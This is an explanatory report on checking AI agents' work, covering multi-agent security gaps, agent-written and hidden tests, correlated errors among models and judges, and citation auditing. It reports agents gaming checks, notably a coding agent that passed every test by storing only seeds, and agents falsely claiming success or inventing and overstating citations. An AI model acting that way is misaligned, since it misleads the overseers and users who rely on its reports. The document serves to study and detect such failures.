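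Omissions often spread from one role to the next. In a task that involved reading files, the planner listed the steps but left out the rule that users may open only files in a certain folder. The engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the code after checking that it was complete. Of the 115 failures in multi-agent systems, 31 began with a similar gap in the plan and 29 with a gap in the design. In another 27, the design added a weakness. All of these came from two frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, which also generate configuration files and other material to accompany the requested code.

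Bai and colleagues report that reviewers rarely flagged the problem in the 170 confirmed cases. This doesn't measure how good the reviewers were, because those cases exclude any weakness that a reviewer caught and the engineer repaired.

The 170 failures make up 16.5% of the traces, but this is not the rate to expect in ordinary programming. Every task came from a dataset built around known security weaknesses, and the researchers chose the second and third batches of 50 to find more examples of particular failure patterns. Of the failures, 107 came from just 26 tasks, on which at least three frameworks left the same kind of weakness. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024. However, the scanner can miss weaknesses, so the true number in this sample may be higher.

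### The database that stopped storing data

Tests can also pass when the program doesn't do its basic job. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) describes a case that computer scientist Ion Stoica presented at a conference. A coding agent made a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a key, about six times faster by no longer storing the data.

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote the database and measured its speed. After about 12 rounds without progress, the speed jumped. The test program calculated each value from its key and a small starting number called a seed. The new version of the database kept only the 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on request. The answers matched what the test program had written, so every correctness test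 passed. A human reviewer found the problem only because the gain seemed surprisingly large.

Krentsel and colleagues, who include Stoica, use the case to separate two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Nobody had written that the database must keep whatever values its users supply. The model gap is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in real use. The test values were predictable, while real users store values that no formula can reproduce. ("Model" here means a description of the environment, not a language model.)

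Using more realistic test values and writing down the missing requirement close separate gaps, and the researchers recommend doing both. Even a formal proof closes neither gap, and additional reviewers don't help if they work from the same incomplete documents.

This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive, because a process that tries many versions and keeps the highest-scoring one tends to find whatever the tests fail to rule out. In the invoice script, the missing rule about currencies is a requirement gap. There is also a model gap if all the test invoices are in euros but some suppliers bill in dollars.

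### Tests that agents write for themselves

Many coding agents write tests without being told to, but this seems to have little effect on how many problems they solve. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 created new test files in 2.4% of its runs and solved 71.8% of the tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% of its runs and solved 63.4%.

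Differences between models could explain that contrast, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four models and compared each with its own earlier runs:

| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved, before and after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359, 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371, 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317, 304 | −49% |
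| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300, 291 | −33% |

None of the differences in tasks solved is statistically significant. But for Kimi K2 Thinking, the results are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points, so its tests may still have been useful. Agents told not to write test files could still run the project's existing tests. Because SWE-bench's tests miss many errors, an agent that used its own test to find and fix an unusual case might get no credit for it.

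All five models that wrote enough files to analyse used more commands that print a value than assertions, so many of the files were not really checks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print commands and 5 assertions per solved task. Printing a value helps an agent understand the code, but the agent still has to notice if the value is wrong, and the terminal agents described earlier missed nearly 40% of their own wrong solutions.

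An agent that misunderstands the task is likely to build the same misunderstanding into its tests. Ma and colleagues found a similar problem with formal specifications, which state exactly what a program must do. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85% of the tasks without a specification and 95% when given a correct one. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit.

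### Tests written first and kept out of reach

A company can avoid this by having somebody else write the acceptance tests before the agent starts, so that the expected results come from the requirement and not from the finished code. The company should store the tests where the agent can neither read nor edit them, because an agent that sees them can fit its program to those cases. Even error messages reveal something about hidden tests, so Krentsel and colleagues advise holding back some inputs for a final evaluation. Lorica gives similar advice.

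The main objection is that hidden tests can reject valid solutions. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not consistently solve. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks. In one task, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different name failed. In another, the tests covered three bugs, but the description covered only one. Because the review included only the tasks that were hardest for o3, the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower.

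The successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, has similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The audit *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* examined 100 random tasks and found that the most common fault was overly lenient tests. In one task, users had to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one.

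Tests can be strict without rejecting much correct work. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit by the company Datacurve, which used a language model to judge solutions to 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong solutions and rejected 24% of the correct ones. The tests in DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, accepted 0.3% and rejected 1.1%. The language model may have misjudged some solutions, but the difference between the benchmarks is large.

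Running a test on several different correct solutions can show whether it is too strict. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes turning errors in wrongly accepted solutions into new tests. The researchers kept a test only if the reference solution passed it, along with every other solution they had not judged wrong. People can also review the tests. For *SWE-sweep* (2026), four reviewers considered whether any reasonable fix would pass the tests for 50 sampled bugs. For all 50, at least three agreed that it would.

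For the invoice script, the task description should include every name, format and rule that the hidden tests depend on, such as the exact wording "needs approval". If a hidden test fails, a person should decide whether the script or the test is wrong before the agent changes anything. Once the agent has seen the details of the failure, that test is no longer hidden, so the final decision should be based on examples the agent hasn't seen.

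### What tests cost

If a programmer who costs $80 an hour needs three hours to write and review the tests for the invoice script, the tests cost $240. Over a year of 200 invoices a month, that is 10 cents per invoice. Language models can write tests more cheaply. Yu and colleagues spent $4.98 for each task whose tests they improved, compared with $80 for UTBoost, but they inspected the results by hand and found overly strict tests in 53 of the 500 tasks. Review can cost much more than writing. OpenAI had five engineers examine every suspect task in SWE-Bench Pro, which would cost $200 per task if each engineer spent half an hour on it at $80 an hour.

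Running the seven tests for the invoice function takes a fraction of a second. Mutation testing multiplies the running time because every planted fault requires another run. A large program with 5,000 planted faults and tests that take ten minutes could need about 35 days on one computer. Planting faults only in code that has changed, and stopping each run at the first failed test, is more practical.

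Tests also need maintenance. If the company raises the approval limit from €5,000 to €10,000, two of the seven tests will fail even though the updated function is correct. A new version of Python or a different operating system can also cause false alarms. An agent can easily update the expected results, but it could hide a real error that way, so a person should approve every change to an acceptance test.

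## Cross-checks against independent sources and second models

For much of an agent's work, nobody has an expected result to test against. The company can still compare the agent's answer with an answer to the same question from a different record, model or calculation. This cross-check exposes an error only if the other answer doesn't share it.

Two checks are independent when one missing an error does not make it likelier that the other misses it. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of errors. If they are independent, both miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If they fail on exactly the same cases, both miss 20%, and the company has paid for the second check without catching anything more. Most pairs lie somewhere in between. If each check misses a share m of the errors, and φ is the correlation between their misses (0 for independent checks, 1 for checks that always fail together), the share that both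 miss is

m² + φm(1 − m)

With m at 20% and φ at 0.4, this is 10.4%, more than two and a half times the figure for independent checks.

A second check also adds false alarms. If two independent checks each flag 10% of correct results and the harness stops any result that either check flags, it will stop 19% of correct results.

### Twenty-seven programs with shared mistakes

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Software engineers once hoped that versions written by separate teams would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

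Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

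Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give different results at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

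Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. They claimed that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, which led to *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification, five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the 200-test screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. In all three languages, many agents computed the circle that passes through three points, although the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

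Majority voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three on 131. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and a vote easily overrules one bad program. At the 95th percentile, voting reduced failures only from 429 to 419. Voting therefore protects well against one program's unusual mistake but does little against a misunderstanding that most programs share.

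### How often language models fail together

Language models learn from overlapping text, so they are likely to share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies, so a better model is not necessarily a more independent checker. A model that grades answers by comparing them with its own will accept any mistake it also makes. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider.

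Later measurements show the same pattern in newer models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics questions (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced a right answer to those questions. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%, so measuring two models at a time can make a large panel look safer than it is.

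A mistake in the answer key would also make models appear to fail together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this on estimation questions by removing the 5.5% of items with suspect answers in the key. The models' shared error changed by only about 5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned the correlation into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the formula is

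effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and five judges were equivalent to nearly 2. On 5.1% of the items, all nine were wrong. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right in almost every unanimous case. Some of these items divide people too, so a "wrong" answer may just be a minority view, but the agreement between models is still striking.

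A vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a company that doesn't already know the answer can't tell which model is right.

People's errors seem to be more independent than models' errors. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors in three models' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

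### Ranking cross-checks by what they share

An independent check has to differ from the agent's work at the point where the error entered. It helps to list what the two have in common:

| Cross-check | What it shares with the agent's work | Example from the invoice run | Error it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model again | Model and documents | The agent's model rereads each invoice | A layout that this model always misreads |
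| Different model | Documents and much of the training text | Another company's model rereads each invoice | A layout that misleads most models |
| Different data source | Sometimes the model that reads it | Compare the ledger with the supplier's monthly statement | A mistake the supplier made in both documents |
| Different method | Usually the documents | A program multiplies quantities by prices and adds them up | A wrong price printed on the invoice |

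Asking the same model again, even in different words, is a poor substitute for asking a different model. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and combined the solutions by majority vote. Groups of three solutions by the same model achieved 27% of the improvement expected if failures were independent, while groups that mixed models achieved 44%. Varying the prompting style made little difference. Groups that shared a style achieved 41%, and groups that mixed styles achieved 44%.

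*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found a similar pattern on estimation questions. On three of its four data sets, the correlation between the errors in two answers was about 0.9 when they came from the same model and about 0.6 when they came from different models.

Selecting models for their different origins adds only a small further benefit. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), it reduced wrong majority answers from 15.4 to 14.4 per 100 with the same number of questions answered.

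The order of the last two rows in the table depends on the error. If the agent read €1,240.00 as €12.40, recalculating the total from the quantities and prices will expose the mistake. If an invoice never reached the company, recalculation can't reveal that, but the supplier's statement will list the invoice. The statement will also show invoice 117 as unpaid, even if the agent's summary lists it as paid.

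Two records are not independent if one was copied from the other, as when the agent copied the outdated bank account from the supplier register. When an invoice arrives with new bank details, a clerk should call the supplier on a number the company already had, because the number on the invoice may come from the same fraudster as the account.

### False success and the judges that missed it

Many companies have a language model read the record of a run and judge whether the agent succeeded, a cross-check listed in the second row of the table. Advani's study of false success is the most detailed test of such judges on agents that claim to have finished.

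The study covers 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, of which 1,730 failed. False success made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records. It made up 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated user could also see the state. Advani warns against concluding from this that a second observer prevents false success. Telecom was the only domain with this setup, had just 15 false successes, and may differ from the others in further ways.

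The rate also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. It typically reasoned that the action must have worked and did not check.

Another 1,879 runs come from AppWorld, the benchmark of personal apps. All of them failed and ended with an explicit status. The agent had recorded success in 75.8% of them, ranging from 88% on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest.

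Advani then had five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) judge a sample of customer-service runs. Each judge reported whether the agent had completed the task and its own confidence in that verdict, which gives every run a suspicion score. The study evaluates these scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

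Advani's best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. A checklist, an instruction to go through the run turn by turn, and even the benchmark's own list of expected actions did no better.

Advani argues that the judges mistook confident wording for completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with claims such as "successfully processed" 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of what had happened. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the closing message helped only some of the judges. On AppWorld there was no closing message, and the judges saw only the sequence of calls. They tended to treat a long sequence as a sign of success. The best result was 0.54, from GPT-4o with an explicit reminder that an agent can't change anything by only reading data.

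### A text classifier as a first filter

A much simpler program did better. Advani trained a classifier on labelled runs, using counts of words and word pairs, and tested it on tasks that were not in the training data. Its AUROC was 0.83. The study then compared it with the best judge at a fixed number of flags:

| Share of runs flagged | False successes found by the judge | False successes found by the classifier | Classifier's flags that were right |
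|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 13% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 89% | 31% |

At the 10% level, half of the classifier's flags were wrong, so Advani recommends using it only to choose which runs a person should review. At the same level, 58% of the judge's flags were right, but the published figures imply that nearly half of the runs in its test were false successes, compared with about 7% in the classifier's test. If 7% of the runs in the judge's test had been false successes, only about 11% of its flags would have been right.

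The classifier learns patterns of wording from one kind of work and does not check anything against the real records. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to 0.69 or lower. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest version recovered to 0.83, while a more complex version got worse. A company would therefore need a few hundred runs with known outcomes before it could rely on such a filter.

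The result may also be partly circular, because Advani labeled the false successes using patterns in the closing message, which the classifier also reads. Training the classifier on everything except that message lowered the AUROC only from 0.934 to 0.924 in the easier test, where tasks could recur, which suggests that this overlap is not the main reason for its success. The classifier's higher score on AppWorld, 0.95, is less useful because all the runs there had failed. It only had to separate claims of success from admissions of failure, which the agent's status field already does.

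### Results with newer judges

All five of Advani's judge models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The closest later test is the final check by Zhang and colleagues, which rejected 61% of the wrong retail runs and 17% of the right ones. At a similar false-alarm rate, Advani's best judge found 25% of the false successes. The models running the final check, which included two versions of DeepSeek V4, saw each message cut to 300 characters and could not access the database.

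This doesn't prove that judges have improved, because Zhang and colleagues counted every kind of wrong run, including those in which the agent admitted a problem, and Advani's judges also recognised such admissions easily. The check was also less useful on airline tasks, where it rejected 25 of 41 wrong runs but 7 of 17 right ones. At those rates, a pass reduces the odds that a run is wrong by only about a third.

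### When a second model helps

A judge is more useful when it has evidence that the agent didn't write, but such evidence isn't always enough. In examples from earlier sections, a judge that was given the extra queries of an invariant check caught most wrong counts. A gate that inspected the machine itself still missed most wrong values because it interpreted the task's documents the same way the agent had.

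Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a judge for agents that operate web pages. It uses GPT-5.2 and works in steps:

1. It writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run, so that the criteria don't adapt to what the agent did.
2. It scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones.
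3. It grades the run with and without the screenshots, which exposes claims that the pictures contradict. Where they conflict, the screenshot counts and the agent's claim doesn't.
4. It looks separately for unwanted side effects, such as an extra item in the shopping cart.

This judge accepted between 1% and 8% of the failed runs. An older judge that used o4-mini accepted at least 22%, and another that used GPT-4o accepted at least 45%. The newer model may explain part of the gain, though Rosset and colleagues attribute it to the combined design. They also refined the judge over 32 rounds against human labels, so it may do worse on unfamiliar work.

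The evidence a judge needs is often already in the record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run ended. The agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

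Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures. The estimate comes from the language model that annotated the runs. No human checked it, and nobody reran the agents with such a judge in place. The sample also contains no successful runs, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. The study does suggest giving the judge the user's original request as a simple precaution, because in some runs a garbled handover led the agents to solve and verify the wrong task.

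A second model can also produce its own answer without seeing the agent's, and a program can then compare the two. For the invoice run, another company's model reads the amount from each PDF. Suppose the agent and the second model each misread 10 of the 200 amounts, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. The second model will then misread about 4 of the 10 amounts the agent misread. If the two give the same wrong amount in 60% of those cases, as in Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, the comparison catches about 7 of the agent's errors and misses 3. It also raises about 6 false alarms, where only the second model was wrong. If the errors were independent, the comparison would catch nearly all 10.

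### What cross-checks cost

Advani's classifier took 1.2 milliseconds per run on an ordinary processor, while a judge took about 4 seconds for one model call. If a second reading took 4 seconds per invoice and cost the same 0.8 cents as Zhang and colleagues' check, reading 200 invoices would take about 13 minutes and cost $1.60. It would take much less time if the harness sent the calls in parallel. Having a clerk review the 13 alarms at $5 each would cost $65, so the model would add little to the total cost.

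Larger panels are harder to justify because nine judges need nine calls per run, and in Kohli's test the last four added only about a fifth of an independent vote. A judge that examines screenshots requires far more computation than one that reads a closing message, since a run with 40 screenshots and 6 criteria needs 240 relevance scores before grading starts.

Checking against an independent data source may not require a model. If a supplier sends its monthly statement as a data file, a program can match it with the ledger in seconds. When bank details change, a five-minute call to confirm them costs $2.50 in a clerk's time, and the company doesn't need the call otherwise.

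## Source links and automated citation checking

When an agent writes a report, it can include source links so that readers can check its claims. A source link connects one claim or figure to the exact passage, cell or record it came from. A list of references at the end is much less useful for checking claims, because a reader who doubts one sentence has to work out which reference applies and where in a 40-page file to look.

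Suppose the finance manager asks an agent for a briefing on supplier 4471 before renewing its contract. According to the briefing, the supplier's revenue fell by 12% in 2025. A checker can ask five separate questions:

| Question | How a checker can answer it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look for it in a catalogue, archive or register | The supplier never published the annual report that the briefing cites |
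| Does the link open it? | Request the page | The supplier has moved the report to another address |
| Does the passage support the claim? | Compare the two texts | Profit fell by 12%, not revenue |
| Is the source reliable? | Find out who produced it and how they knew | The figure comes from a competitor's blog |
| Does every claim that needs a source have one? | Go through the briefing sentence by sentence | A warning about price rises has no link |

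The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that covers the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to source reliability. Existing audits cover only parts of it.

### Citation precision and recall

Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that are fully supported by the sources they cite. Citation precision is the share of all citations that support their claim. Much of the field takes these measures from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues published in 2023 in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. For example, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) credits ALCE for the standard way of measuring recall. When two sources each support half of a claim, ALCE counts both citations as correct, because the claim needs both.

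Suppose the briefing on supplier 4471 makes ten claims that all need a source:

| Claims | Links | Links that support their claim | Claims with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5: one correct link each | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6: one correct link, one to an unrelated page | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 7: the linked page supports half the claim | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8: the linked page doesn't mention the claim | 1 | 0 | 0 |
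| 9 and 10: no link | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | 6 |

Precision is 6/9, or 67%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. If the agent removes the links from claims 7 and 8 but keeps the claims, precision rises to 86% and recall stays at 60%, although the briefing is no better. A company therefore needs both figures. If the agent deletes claims 7 to 10, recall rises to 100%, but the briefing may now lack an important fact. Neither measure shows whether a claim is true, because claim 9 may be right without a link and claim 1 is wrong if its source is wrong.

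### How an automated checker works

A checker can process a report in five steps:

1. Split the report into single claims and match each citation to the claims it covers.
2. Fetch the cited page.
3. Find the passage that bears on the claim.
4. Judge whether the passage supports the claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradicts it.
5. Send failures back to the agent or to a person.

Every step of citation checking can go wrong. For the first step, *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary program that applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that have none. Agents often cite this way, but the rule can also link a sentence to a source that the agent didn't intend for it. Splitting the report into claims also removes context. Nobody can check "it fell by 12%" without knowing what fell, so the verification agent in *DeepFact*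 (2026) reads the whole report before it checks a claim.

A page may still be live when the request in the second step fails. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that many academic publishers respond to automated requests with code 403, "forbidden". When they opened such pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live. The checker should record these links as unknown and try to reach the pages another way.

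In the third step, the checker may overlook the right passage. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters before judging whether it was on topic, so a table further down did not affect that judgment. A model that looks for a passage may also make one up. Hirsch and colleagues guard against this by having the model copy every supporting passage and then checking that the copied words appear in the source. If repeated attempts fail, they record the evaluation as failed instead of guessing.

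For the fourth step, Onweller and colleagues use only two verdicts. A claim passes if the source supports it or is consistent with it, and fails if the source contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the matter uncertain. Two verdicts are enough to score a report, but an agent that has to repair the report needs more detail. It should correct a claim that the source contradicts, narrow one that has partial support, and either delete an unsupported claim or find another source for it.

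Correcting bad links depends on whether the agent acts on the results of the check. Rao and colleagues gave models a tool that tests links, but the small model gpt-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. Its final answers still contained 48 invented links after up to 14 rounds of correction. A company should limit the number of rounds and then pass any unresolved claim to a person.

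### Quotations, saved copies and links to cells

Matching exact quotations removes much of the judgement from citation checking. The agent has to supply the sentence it relies on, and a program searches for that sentence in the source. This catches invented quotations and correct quotations linked to the wrong page. Text from PDF files often has missing spaces or broken words, so the program should ignore spacing and line breaks to avoid rejecting genuine quotations.

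Matching a quotation to its source confirms the wording, but not that the meaning is clear without the surrounding text. For example, "Revenue fell by 12%" may be quoted exactly but come from a paragraph about a different subsidiary. Hirsch and colleagues tested verbatim extracts from web pages in two research systems and found that 3.8% in one and 6.4% in the other had lost context that a reader needed.

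Web pages can change after the agent has read them. If the harness saves the text of each page with the date and a checksum, a reviewer can see what the agent read. Saved copies also help reviewers distinguish a page that has gone offline from one that never existed.

A figure from the company's own data needs a link to the cell or query that produced it. For example, if the agent's summary of the invoice run gives a total of €312,400, the link should contain the ledger query and the entry numbers of the 200 records it returned. A program can then rerun the query and compare the result with the printed figure without using a model. This exposes a mistyped total or one that was correct before somebody changed an entry. It doesn't expose a wrong query, such as one that includes drafts in a total of posted invoices, but the query is short enough for an accountant to read.

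W3C PROV is a web standard for recording which activity, and which person or program, produced a piece of data. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should also record, in each link between a claim and its evidence, how the evidence bears on the claim, including where the evidence contradicts it.

### Audits of research agents

Research agents search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. Two studies complement the audits by Rao and Onweller. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked agents' citations on unsolved biomedical questions. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined whether agents' conclusions were stronger than their evidence.

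| Audit | What it covered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Ten models and agents, 100 research questions | 5–18% of links were dead, including 3–13% that were probably invented |
| Onweller and colleagues | 14 models, 130 research questions | Among the leading models, at least 94% of links worked, but sources supported only 39–77% of claims |
| Jeong | 4,863 citations | 0.7% didn't lead to a real paper; 15.9% of the rest didn't support the claim |
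| Singha Roy and colleagues | Seven systems, four sets of questions | 23–93% of conclusions were materially overstated |

Rao and colleagues counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it. This method also counts real pages that nobody archived as invented, though the researchers expect their other exclusions to outweigh this overcount. Their abstract reports a total of 53,090 links, but the counts for the ten models add up to 23,269. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

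Google's research agent had the highest rate of invented links, 13.3%, and supplied 113 links per question. OpenAI's supplied 41 links per question and invented 3.5% of them, a lower rate than most of the simpler search models. Most of its dead links led to pages that once existed, which suggests that it found them through a real search.

An easy way to reduce broken links is to let models test their links while writing. When Rao and colleagues did this with three models, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures exclude links whose status was unknown, which made up 20% of Claude's. In a sample of unknown links from all three models, about 11% were broken. If that rate applies to Claude, another 2% of its links were broken.

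Repairing a broken link does not ensure that the source supports the claim. One agent in Jeong's audit reported that a vaccine's efficacy had stayed at about 91% and cited a real paper in the medical database PubMed, but the paper was an eye study with no mention of a vaccine. The figure was roughly correct and the agent named the right trial, so only the paper's identifier was wrong. Jeong suspects that such citations do more harm than invented ones because readers trust a link that opens, but has not tested this.

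The audits report widely different levels of support, partly because their tests differ. Onweller and colleagues failed every uncertain case and applied one citation to several sentences, so they may have judged some claims too harshly. They also found that support fell as agents searched more. With at most two tool calls, sources supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims, but with up to 150 calls they supported 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and stayed on topic throughout, so a company that checks only for working, relevant links would miss the drop in support.

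Agents often cite pages they haven't read. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, which rarely have room for a study's limitations. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) cites studies that found similar problems among people, with errors in about 20% of published citations and 80% of authors citing work without reading the full text.

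Giving the agents the full documents helped a little, as did instructing them to match the strength of their claims to the evidence. Doing both helped much more, and the rate of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5.

Citations can also get lost in a multi-agent system. Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors in final reports by AI-Q, Nvidia's open-source research system, and found that 84.7% began with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report from the others' notes. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a link that was in the notes. In one experiment the researchers told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and in another they replaced the written notes with original extracts. These changes raised citation recall by 5%.

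### Invented references in published work

Invented references have reached courts and journals. Rao and colleagues point to *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York court sanctioned a lawyer for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a study in *The Lancet* that searched about 2.5 million papers published from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 invented citations in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with an invented citation rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

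The other study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), estimated that four collections of papers contained 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. The two totals aren't comparable, since one counts the cases found and the other is an estimate for different papers, but both studies found a rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) also found a rise at three leading conferences on language technology. Nearly 300 papers from 2024 and 2025 had at least one invented reference, and half of these appeared at the most recent conference.

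Invented references are hard to count accurately. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. After a reader's question, İlter repeated the audit from the papers' source files and published a correction, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), which reported that only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were invented.

The first program read citations from PDF files and often captured extra text after an identifier, which made the lookup fail. None of the 939 references it flagged was among the 13 invented ones. It extracted nothing from 16 papers, which contained nine of the 13. The new audit recorded failed lookups as a separate outcome and never treated them as proof that a work didn't exist.

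Nine of the invented citations mixed real and false details, such as a real paper's subject with the names of people who did not write that paper. Two of the nine had the real paper's correct identifier, so looking it up seemed to confirm them. An automatic comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine. A checker should compare the title, authors, venue and identifier with a single catalogue record, and a person should review any mismatches.

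That still leaves many flags to review. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, manual review confirmed that 30 of 464 flagged references (about 6%) were invented. The reviewers counted only clear cases, so some of the other flags may also have been correct.

### How reliable the verdicts are, and what they cost

Hirsch and colleagues tested their checker against human labels on 50 sentences. Two graduate students labelled each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The checker matched the human labels for 76% of the sentences, but with so small a sample the true figure could be anywhere from about 63% to 86%.

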